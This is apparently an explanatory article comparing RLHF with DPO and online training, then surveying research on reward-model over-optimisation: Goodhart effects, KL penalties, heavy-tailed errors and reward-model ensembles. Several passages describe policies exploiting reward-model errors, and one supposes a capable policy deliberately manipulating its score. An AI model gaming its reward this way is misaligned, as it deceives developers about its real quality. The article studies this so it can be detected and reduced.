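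If both networks are too weak but can express the same rewards, RLHF and DPO perform equally well. Online DPO beats both in some cases because it fits the reward best on the responses the current policy generates. If the networks can express different rewards, neither route is better in general.

The policy seems more likely to be too weak than the reward model is. A reward model only has to score a finished response, but a DPO policy has to learn the action value of every token, which depends on the reward and on how the reference policy would probably continue the text. This may be why developers can often use a small reward model with a much larger policy.

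Shi and colleagues tested the predictions on GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), using another GPT-2 model to define the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was weakened. Online DPO did better when only the reward model was weakened, and also when both were, probably because the reward model was the weaker of the two. These results match the theory, but they don't show which case applies to a large assistant, because the researchers chose the restrictions to create each case.

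Shi and colleagues also cite the original DPO experiment on film reviews as a case where DPO won because the reward model was weak. That is at best part of the explanation, because DPO also beat PPO when PPO trained on the true reward, which was the classifier's scores.

### How many comparisons does each route need?

Even when both networks are adequate, one route may need more data. Shi and colleagues studied a simple task with a two-token response, where the network represents the text with d numerical features. Only k of these features affect the reward for the first token. Preferences might have this structure because people often care about only a few things, such as the price of a phone.

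A reward model can use this structure by learning weights for those k features and ignoring the rest. The best policy is more complicated because its choice of first token has to account for the second tokens likely to follow, which can involve all d features. DPO therefore has to learn a target with many more parts.

The researchers measured the average squared error in the predicted reward gap between two responses. With n comparisons, and ignoring constants, the errors are

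DPO: at least d / n

reward model limited to k features: at most k × ln d / n

If d is 10,000 and k is 10, then k × ln d is about 92, so the reward model's error is about 109 times smaller. With 100 million comparisons, DPO's error is at least 0.0001 and the reward model's is at most about 0.0000009.

The lower limit on DPO's error applies only when n, the number of comparisons, is of the order of d² or more, which is 100 million here. For smaller datasets, the proof doesn't rule out a better result for DPO. Even the Skywork project gathered only 40 million comparisons.

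The reward model's result also depends on an impractical way of fitting it, because finding the best 10 features out of 10,000 could mean checking about 3 × 10³³ combinations. Shi and colleagues also analyse a method that a computer can run efficiently, but it guarantees only that the error is at most √(k × ln d / n). With 100 million comparisons, this bound is about 0.001, ten times DPO's lower limit. The bound is lower than d / n only below about a million comparisons, where the limit on DPO no longer applies. The theorem therefore shows that a reward model can need less data in principle, but not how much less it needs with ordinary training.

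A small experiment by Shi and colleagues gave a similar result. They trained GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, once as a reward model and once with DPO. The reward model began to outperform DPO as the number of comparisons fell, on both general quality and safety.

### Why does a reward model help if it adds no information?

Several groups compared the routes directly in 2024. According to Shi and colleagues, Xu and colleagues tested Llama models on safety and programming tasks and found that RLHF with a perfect reward signal beat DPO. Shi and colleagues also report that Ivison and colleagues, who had earlier used DPO for Tulu 2, found that RLHF could beat it with a good reward model. In a study separate from their work on loss functions, Tang and colleagues also found an advantage for online training. Swamy and colleagues report that Tang and colleagues tested several explanations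 and concluded that feedback on the policy's own responses is inherently more useful.

The advantage does not always appear. In 2025, Malik and colleagues trained policies using PPO with many different reward models, and most performed about as well as a DPO model trained on the same preference data. PPO and DPO also differ in their optimiser, scoring method and training responses, so comparing them can't show which of these differences matters.

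Swamy and colleagues therefore used the DPO loss for both routes. They started both from the same fine-tuned Pythia model and the same human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They trained one policy directly on the comparisons. For the other, they fitted a reward model to the comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, and paired the highest-scoring summary with the lowest-scoring one. They trained the second policy on these pairs, with the same settings and number of steps.

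GPT-4o preferred the second policy's summaries, which had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher. This gap stayed roughly constant as the amount of human data varied. A round of training on reward-model pairs also improved a policy that had already been trained with ordinary DPO on the same comparisons.

This is puzzling because all the reward model's information about human preferences came from those comparisons. Training the reward model can lose some of that information but cannot add to it, by a theorem of information theory called the data-processing inequality. Sampling more summaries from the policy adds no information about human preferences either.

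The gap may arise partly because ordinary DPO doesn't keep the policy close enough to the reference policy. But both policies in the experiment had the same penalty, and Swamy and colleagues cite earlier studies in which adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not fully close the gap.

The extra pairs could also make the optimisation easier, as a few redundant numbers make a Sudoku easier to solve. But nearly tripling the number of pairs, by adding prompts from the SFT dataset, barely improved the win rate. This is evidence against the idea, although the benefit could have levelled off before the researchers added the extra prompts.

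Reward models might also make better use of varied data. To test this, the researchers built a less varied dataset in which the fine-tuned model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. A round of training on pairs ranked by the reward model still improved the DPO policy.

The reward models were indeed more accurate than the policies' implicit rewards. They were better at predicting unseen comparisons and at choosing the best of n summaries. But the same network had learned from the same data in both cases, so the difference in accuracy also needs an explanation.

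Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. In a maze, checking that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall is simpler than knowing which way to turn at every junction. If neural networks need less data to learn simple functions, a reward model can learn the simple rule for judging. The next stage then searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO has to search among all policies.

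Two results suggest that summaries are easy to judge in this sense. A reward model much smaller than the policy worked almost as well for choosing among summaries as one of the same size, and a much larger one worked no better.

The explanation also predicts that the gap should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues first tested this with two-word summaries, which require little planning. The extra round raised the win rate by about one point at most. They then defined quality by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. To judge by this measure, a model must effectively have learned the reference summary, so it could also write it. The extra round gave no improvement, although another pass of ordinary DPO still raised the score slightly.

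These tests are more convincing than an explanation devised after seeing the results. But they involve one task and fairly small models, and changing the task may have removed some other advantage of reward models.

### Why are implicit rewards less accurate?

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) accept that the difficulty of writing may explain why DPO policies are worse, but dispute that it also explains why their implicit rewards are less accurate.

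In principle, training can make a model's implicit reward accurate without teaching the model to write good responses. The implicit reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed, not on how high it is. With beta at 0.1, making a response about 150 times as likely raises its implicit reward by 0.5. If its original probability was one in a trillion, the model will still almost never write it.

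Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. They trained Pythia-1B to prefer correct routes to incorrect ones, once as an explicit reward model with a separate output layer for the reward, and once as an implicit reward model. On new networks, the explicit model was 98.0% accurate and the implicit one 99.3%. But the implicit model could not produce any correct routes, even for the networks in its training data.

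The researchers instead blame the implicit reward's dependence on exact wording. An explicit reward model calculates the reward from a hidden representation, a list of numbers that encodes the whole response. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so learning to prefer "Yes, I agree" should also raise the reward of "That's right".

An implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of individual tokens, and raising one token's probability lowers others. Suppose a reply could begin with "Yes" or "Certainly", each with a probability of 0.4. If training raises "Yes" to 0.7, "Certainly" might fall to 0.2. With beta at 0.1, the implicit reward for "Certainly" falls by 0.07, although the two words mean the same thing.

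Razin and colleagues tested the effect on prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They labelled four agreeing replies as preferred and four disagreeing ones as rejected. After training, both kinds of reward model ranked these replies perfectly. On paraphrases of the replies, the explicit models were 100% accurate and the implicit ones about 2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models had learned to rank almost every paraphrase the wrong way round.

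Real datasets contain much more varied wording, so the effect is smaller. The experiments used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on general chat (UltraFeedback) or mathematics (RewardMATH). The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
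| General chat | The same test pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Explicit rewards were much better when the subject stayed the same but the wording changed. They had no advantage on a new subject, and implicit rewards trained on chat were ten points better on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not explain this reversal. Their theory also assumes that the hidden representations stay fixed. These change in ordinary training, though the experiments above allowed for that.

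This account may also fit the ROUGE-L result of Swamy and colleagues. ROUGE-L rewards particular words, so an implicit reward that depends on exact wording should be at little disadvantage on it. So the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. Both may be true, since one concerns how hard the target is to learn and the other concerns how learning spreads from one response to another.

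Shi and colleagues cite these accuracy results to support their claim that DPO needs more data. Razin and colleagues point out that the theorem relies on an unusual kind of reward model and a fitting method tailored to one particular reward. The results show that explicit rewards are often more accurate, but not that the sparse structure in the theorem is the reason.

### What does on-policy data add?

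RLHF adds both a separate reward model and training on the policy's own responses. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) present a theory of online DPO that covers training on the policy's own responses without a reward model.

The benefit comes from coverage, which is how well the sampled responses represent those that the best policy would write. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain kind of good answer once in 1,000 responses. A batch of 10,000 responses contains about ten such answers. If training on them makes this kind of answer ten times as likely, the next batch contains about 100, which allows a much more precise estimate of how good they are. A fixed dataset of the same size from the reference policy still has only about ten.

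Kim and colleagues express the saving with three quantities. C measures how poorly the starting policy may cover the best one, R limits how far apart the two policies' parameters can be, and ε is the largest acceptable error in the final parameters. Leaving out constants and some other factors, the numbers of comparisons needed are

fixed data: C / ε²

on-policy data: the larger of R² / ε² and C × ln(R / ε)

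If C is 1,000, R is 7 and ε is 0.1, learning from fixed data takes about 100,000 comparisons, and learning from on-policy data takes about 5,000. With on-policy data, poor coverage still increases the number of comparisons needed at the start, but not the number needed for each further gain in precision.

The proof assumes a simplified policy and, more importantly, a labeller whose choices reflect the true preferences. Kim and colleagues note that with an imperfect labeller, the policy converges to the labeller's preferences instead. The proof therefore explains why fresh human judgements of the policy's own responses are valuable, but it doesn't explain the gain that Swamy and colleagues found, because their new labels came from a reward model fitted to the old comparisons.

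They also warn against replacing the reference policy with the latest policy after every round. Each round then applies the full effect of the reward again, so the policy after K rounds is the same as after a single round with beta divided by K. Suppose two replies start out equally likely, one has a reward higher by 1, and beta is 1. The better reply is then 2.7 times as likely as the other after one round, 20 times after three and 22,000 times after ten. Eventually the policy always gives the reply with the highest reward, which is not the policy that RLHF and DPO are meant to find. Keeping the original reference policy avoids this.

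A model's own responses are not always the best training data. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared them with the fixed responses in UltraFeedback. The preference model PairRM labelled both sets, so only the source of the responses differed. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length.

| Training pairs | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B, after SFT only | Phi-2 2.7B |
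|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Fixed | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own responses | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Fixed, then fixed again | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Fixed, then own responses | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |

Llama-3 always gained more from its own responses, and two rounds of training on them raised its score to 44.5%. Zephyr first needed training on the fixed pairs, and then its own responses helped much more. Phi-2 became slightly worse when it trained on its own responses, whether from the start or after a round of fixed pairs.

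Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first needs varied responses to learn what people prefer, and later needs high-quality ones to refine its behaviour. This fits the coverage theory, since a weak model's samples may contain no good answer for the labeller to choose. The researchers report that their conclusions also hold for the models Qwen 2.5 and Pythia, and for SLiC-HF. But Phi-2's changes are only a point or two, which is weak evidence for two distinct stages.

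The labeller can also limit the benefit. *CroCo* (2026), a method for training models in several languages on their own responses, compares ordinary DPO with online DPO, using a Skywork reward model to score responses in both. Ordinary DPO's score rose about 0.6 above the baseline within 200 steps and stayed there. Online DPO's score stayed within 0.2 of the baseline and was much less stable. The proposed explanation is that online training repeatedly exploited the reward model's biases, while ordinary DPO used its scores only once, to build the dataset. On-policy sampling can therefore make a poor reward model more harmful.

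The narrower dataset of Swamy and colleagues gives some evidence about the effect of the reward model alone. Every summary in it came from the fine-tuned model, so the data were already on-policy at the start of training. One round of training on new samples labelled by the reward model did about as well as ordinary DPO on GPT-4o's labels. The reward model gave no clear benefit until training had changed the policy and its new responses needed labels. This suggests that a reward model is useful mainly because it can label responses that people haven't seen, and its better handling of new wording should help with that.

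Another way to separate the two effects is to use a reward model's scores without sampling new responses. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) first fits an explicit preference model to the comparisons, then trains the policy so that its implicit rewards match that model's scores for the same fixed responses. Unlike ordinary DPO, this gives the policy a numerical target for each response. Kim and colleagues tested related methods with fixed and on-policy responses, and the on-policy versions performed better. On-policy data can therefore help even when both versions learn from a reward model's scores.

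### How do developers combine them?

Developers of open models often use direct methods and reinforcement learning at different stages of training. Tulu 3, for example, went through DPO before reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Several model families from 2025 still used DPO or a variant.

Direct methods are especially attractive when each response takes a long time to produce. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains an agent to research questions over many steps. After SFT, the model makes several attempts at each task. *OffSeeker* pairs each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, which gives four comparisons per task and about 21,000 in total, and trains the model on them with DPO. The attempts come from the fine-tuned model itself, so the data start out on-policy, but the model doesn't have to generate new attempts throughout training. Swamy and colleagues expect online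 training to have a larger advantage on long tasks like these, so the agent may perform worse than it would with online training.

Some tasks allow reinforcement learning without a learned reward model. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against tests, which makes the reward much more reliable. Shi and colleagues expect RLHF to do at least as well as DPO in a similar case, where the reward is correct and only the policy may be too weak. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were also trained with reinforcement learning on their own responses.

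The policy still has to produce some correct answers to learn from. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On a model with 0.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO scored 32.5%, slightly below the best offline methods, and used 46 times as much compute. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it scored 58.0%, compared with 54.4% for SFT and 49.8% for DPO. The larger model produced enough correct solutions that its training data improved as the model did.

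These gains did not carry over to other skills. The methods' scores differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K but by less than half a point on average on three tests of general reasoning. Developers also still need people's preferences, or a model that predicts them, for matters such as tone or how much detail a user wants, which checkable answers can't be used directly to judge.

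## What goes wrong when a reward model is optimised too hard?

A reward model only estimates what people want, so it rates some responses too highly. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both favour high-scoring responses, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Light selection mostly picks good responses, but as selection gets heavier, it can pick more and more overrated ones. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

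*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that accidentally learned to reward responses containing apologies. A policy trained with this model can score higher by apologising, whether or not the apology helps the user.

The proxy reward is the score the reward model has learned to give, and the gold reward is the score that stands for what people really want. The policy is over-optimised when further training or selection raises the proxy reward while the gold reward falls.

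### Selecting on a noisy score

In the simplest case, the proxy reward is the gold reward plus random noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, call the result regressional Goodhart, a term from a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. If the gold reward and the noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution, a response with a given proxy reward has an expected gold reward of

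average gold + (proxy − average gold − average noise) × V(gold) / [V(gold) + V(noise)]

V is the variance, a measure of how spread out a quantity is. Suppose both averages are 0 and both variances are 1, so that the fraction is ½. A response with a proxy reward of 2 then has an expected gold reward of 1, and one with a proxy reward of 4 has an expected gold reward of 2. The proxy overstates quality by more as the proxy reward increases, but expected quality still rises. More noise makes the fraction smaller but never negative, so this kind of error makes selection less effective without making the chosen responses worse.

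For the gold reward to fall, the errors must behave differently. Suppose a policy writes three kinds of response:

- 90% are mediocre, with a gold reward and a proxy reward of 0.
- 9.9% are excellent, with a gold reward and a proxy reward of 2.
- 0.1% are rambling, with a gold reward of −1 and a proxy reward of 5.

The table shows the average rewards when the system picks the response with the highest proxy reward out of n.

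| n | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 1.82 | 1.70 |
| 1,000 | 3.90 | 0.10 |

Twenty responses usually include an excellent one and have only a 2% chance of including a rambling one. With 1,000 responses, that chance is 63%, and a rambling response always gets the highest score if there is one.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in quality to the reward model's errors on unusual responses, which they call extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, even when they are far longer than any it was trained on. Length may also go with quality only because informative answers tend to be long, in which case selecting longer answers need not make them more informative (causal Goodhart). A capable policy might also manipulate its score deliberately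 (adversarial Goodhart). The researchers thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and warned that their measurements might not apply to models that could.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Measuring over-optimisation with human labels would take a very large number of them, because the differences in quality are often small. Gao and colleagues instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model of Ouyang and colleagues in place of human labellers. This gold model scored 100,000 pairs of responses, and the higher-scoring response in each pair was always labelled as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

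They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty. For best-of-n, a formula gives the KL divergence from the original policy:

KL = ln n − (n − 1) / n

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the original policy's gold reward set to 0, the results fitted two simple curves:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b × d)

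reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b × ln d)

The coefficient a describes the initial improvement, and b describes how strongly errors reduce it as the policy moves further. Both depend on the reward model and the method.

The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a / (2b), with a gold reward of a² / (4b). If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to an n of about 1,400 and a gold reward of 1.25. Sampling 43 times as many responses (n = 60,000, or 10 nats) lowers the gold reward to about 1.16.

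For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b × ln d. The gold reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals b × exp(a/b − 1). If a is 1 and b is 0.4, the gold reward peaks at 1.79 when d = 4.48, or 20 nats, and falls to 0.79 by 100 nats.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at up to n = 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the original data. The curve for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start of training, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

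These curves show averages over many prompts, and individual prompts are much less regular. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best-of-10 answer was a sponge, which is correct, with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best-of-100 answer described a tornado and had a proxy reward of 0.90 but a gold reward of −0.34. The best-of-30,000 answer described a pothole and had a gold reward of 0.55, higher than the sponge's, so the gold model also makes mistakes.

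### What moves the peak?

Larger proxy reward models led to higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation. For reinforcement learning, a stayed nearly constant as the proxy grew, while b fell smoothly. A small change in b can have a large effect. In the invented example, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the peak gold reward from 1.79 to 3.09 and moves the peak from 20 to 106 nats.

More comparisons also helped, but the coefficients changed less regularly with the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. Repeating the data didn't help much. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.684, compared with 0.693 for guessing and 0.655 for one pass over 8,000 comparisons. The researchers caution that the threshold may be specific to their set-up, since some of their other findings at OpenAI contradicted the claim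 that it was about the same for every model size.

A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was about the same. Larger policies therefore didn't seem to exploit the reward model more, although the researchers tested only two policy sizes.

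Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows much less optimisation with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. At equal proxy rewards, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty, which developers often use to prevent over-optimisation, had the same effect on the gold reward as ending training early. A larger penalty made the policy stop moving sooner. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward without measurably improving the gold reward, so it widened the gap between them. The researchers note that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

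Other teams have reproduced the rise and fall of the gold reward with open models, and Rafailov and colleagues later found the same pattern in direct methods. However, using a gold model leaves out errors in human judgement. People may choose responses that only appear to meet their needs, so even a reward model that copied those choices perfectly would be a flawed target.

### How much do more comparisons help?

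Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a formula for the effect of data that Gao and colleagues could not find. For M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they conclude that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K))

The policy can't use all the information in the comparisons about which responses are good if it stays at a small KL divergence from the initial model, but at a large divergence it has no more of that information left to use.

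Their theory treats alignment as choosing from a list of possible responses. Each response's gold reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and each response suits a given prompt with probability p. They prove that no policy can gain more than

s × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The proof has two parts:

1. A policy that knows nothing about the rewards earns the average. Moving the mean of a normal distribution up by g requires at least g² / (2s²) nats, so K nats can raise the average reward by at most s × √(2K).
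2. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about the others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The highest of N draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most s × √(2 × ln N) above the mean.

The researchers show that a policy can come close to this limit. They take √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which takes at most M comparisons and gives the full ranking. The policy then samples up to exp(K) suitable responses and picks the highest-ranked one. They prove a similar result for noisy labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

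If s is 1 and p is 0.01, the limit set by the data is 2.9 for 3,000 comparisons and 4.2 for 300,000. A hundred times as much data raises the limit by only 45%. The useful KL divergence also grows slowly, by about 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase in data.

The theory explains why gains level off, but not why the gold reward falls. In the construction that comes close to the limit, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons, so allowing more KL divergence never hurts. The theory also assumes the rewards are independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third, whereas real reward models are useful because they can apply what they learn to new responses.

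The researchers tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them to make 300 comparisons per prompt. The smallest training set had 600 comparisons from two prompts, and the largest had 300,000 from all 1,000. Because larger training sets also had more varied prompts, the experiment can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more variety.

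They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest gold reward it reached across many values of n. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

These results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they hardly distinguish √(ln M) from ln M. With noisy labels, ln M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better (95.4% against 95.1% for best-of-n). Statistical tests found no significant difference between the two curves for that proxy, with or without noise, but favoured √(ln M) for both larger proxies with noiseless labels. If we scale the two curves to match at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ between those points by at most about 4% of the total rise.

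Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula with human labels or by training a policy. Besides best-of-n, they simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting the 8,192 responses according to the formula for the best policy. A real training run can produce responses that the original policy would almost never write, and a proxy's errors may be worse on those responses. Finding the peaks required the gold reward, so they show only what was achievable.

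### When can a KL penalty fail?

Using a KL penalty relies on the assumption that a policy close to the original can't exploit the reward model very much. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this is false if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function as t grows. Extreme errors are rare, but still common enough for a policy to exploit while staying close to the original.

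The policy can then write ordinary responses nearly all the time and occasionally write one with an enormous score. Suppose the chance of a proxy reward above t is 1/t³ under the original policy, for t of at least 1. Responses with a reward above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion and an average reward of 1,500. Raising their combined probability to 1% increases the average proxy reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original policy. Raising the probability of rewards above 100,000 to 0.01% instead also adds about 15, but with a KL divergence of only 0.0024 nats. The policy can get the same gain with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero by using ever more extreme responses. The gold reward hardly changes, because almost all the responses are the same as before.

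If the proxy reward follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising its average by 15 requires a KL divergence of at least 112 nats. If the gold reward and the error are independent and both follow normal distributions with a variance of 1, the best policy's average gold reward rises by 1 / beta. Weakening the KL penalty by lowering beta from 1 to 0.1 then increases this gain from 1 to 10.

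Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of token sequences, some random and some written by a Llama model. The score distributions were mostly close to normal, though the test on random text was ambiguous for the larger reward model. They also searched for sequences that the larger model would score very highly. Producing the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence from the original language model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it can't rule out more extreme errors.

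Gao and colleagues still saw the gold reward fall, and Kwa and colleagues think this was because the errors were not independent of quality. The earlier example shows how errors can depend on quality. No score in it exceeds 5, so the errors are not heavy-tailed, but the rambling responses are the worst kind and have the largest error. A KL penalty can therefore fail even when the errors are light-tailed.

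Clipping rewards to a fixed range removes heavy tails, but it can leave a trading program, for example, with no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one. The theorem shows only that a bad policy with a high reward exists, and training might not find it.

### Using several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, a response that only one of them overrates should be easy to detect. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five copies of a reward model with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores:

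- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the scores

Suppose three reward models give reply A scores of 1, 1 and 4, and all give reply B 1.5. Taking the mean ranks A higher, by 2 to 1.5. Taking the lowest score ranks B higher, by 1.5 to 1, and so does the variance method with a penalty weight of 0.5. These two pessimistic methods reduce the influence of a single reward model that makes a large mistake.

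The researchers used a set-up like Gao and colleagues', with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n on up to 12,500 responses, neither pessimistic method showed any over-optimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. The final gold reward was up to about 30% higher with an ensemble than with a single reward model when no labels were reversed, and up to about 75% higher when some were.

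With PPO, the pessimistic methods reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a beta of 0.01 eliminated it with no noticeable loss of performance. With a single reward model, eliminating over-optimisation required a beta of 0.2, which made the final policy considerably worse. Four or five reward models were enough to get most of the benefit.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic about ensembles after testing them on human preference data. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and made five reward models from each. These reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two reward models built on different language models each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time.

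Combining scores from different reward models requires care, because comparisons don't fix a model's zero point. One model might score two replies 11 and 10, while another scores them 1 and 0. The lowest score would always come from the second model. The researchers therefore added a term to the training loss that kept the scores for each pair centred near zero.

Ensembles of reward models built on different language models worked best. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n with such an ensemble beat the fine-tuned policy 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model. It won 87.3% of the time with an ensemble built on a single language model and 85.3% with an individual reward model. The ensembles of Coste and colleagues all shared one language model, so more varied ones might have done better.

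But no ensemble can detect a mistake that all its members make. After PPO with an ensemble trained on helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the human data. Summaries became twice as long, although people had only slightly preferred longer ones. When the reward measured factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made errors less likely but the summaries less useful.

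The over-optimisation Eisenstein and colleagues measured also depended on the judge. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble, and its scores did not show some of the decline found using PaLM 2, a separate language model. A gold model that shares the proxy's training data may therefore make a remedy look better than it is.

Training and running several reward models takes a lot of memory and compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a design that needs less of both, in which one network has three output layers that each produce a score. In a test with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, this design reached a gold reward similar to that of three separate reward models. However, the three outputs share almost all of the network, so they may share more mistakes than separate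 models would.

### Stopping in time and staying accurate

Stopping at the peak would avoid over-optimisation, but the proxy reward doesn't show where the peak is, so developers need some measurements of true quality. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) proposes a method that combines the reference policy with reward models to choose responses when a model is in use. The developer sets the weight on each model using a small number of responses with known gold rewards. For mathematics problems, the correct answers can provide these rewards. The method is less useful for qualities such as tone, where each gold reward would require careful human judgement.

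Another approach is to guide training towards policies on which the reward model remains accurate. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derive a link between a reward model's accuracy and the flatness of the solution that training reaches, where flat means that small changes to the policy's parameters barely change the objective. They penalise large gradients to favour flat solutions, and report that the resulting policies won more often when GPT judged their responses.

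They also found that periodically resetting the reference policy during training led to flatter solutions and more accurate rewards. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' warning that repeated resets push a policy towards always giving the highest-reward response. Both can be true if resets help a policy reach a good region at first but lead to over-optimisation when training continues for too long.

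Developers can also update the reward model as the policy changes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* does this by giving the reward model access to the policy's hidden representations. In an illustration of eight over-optimised responses and eight normal ones, the two groups had clearly different representations, but sixteen examples are too few to show how reliable this signal is.

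A more direct solution is to collect new human comparisons of the policy's latest responses and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula that if k rounds of training each cover an equal share of the distance d, and a and b stay the same, the gold reward for reinforcement learning rises by b × d × ln k. In the example with a at 1, b at 0.4 and d at 4.48, splitting training into two rounds would raise the gold reward from 1.79 to 3.03. They did not test this prediction, and it must fail for very short rounds, where their formula no longer holds.

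## Do methods without a reward model over-optimise too?

Two-stage RLHF over-optimises because the policy keeps producing new responses and a flawed reward model keeps scoring them. Direct methods have no separate score to exploit, and ordinary DPO doesn't sample responses during training. It trains the model to tell preferred from rejected responses in a fixed set of pairs, which is a classification problem. The usual danger in classification is overfitting, which developers can normally detect by checking the loss on held-out pairs.

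*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that direct methods over-optimise even without a separate reward model, and that held-out loss is a poor guide to when this happens.

### The same rise and fall

The researchers fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They then trained each one on about 92,000 comparisons with DPO, IPO and the hinge version of SLiC, using seven values of beta, for a total of 63 runs. Each run made one pass over the data. To measure quality, the researchers had each trained model summarise 256 new posts and used GPT-4 to compare the results with the dataset's own summaries.

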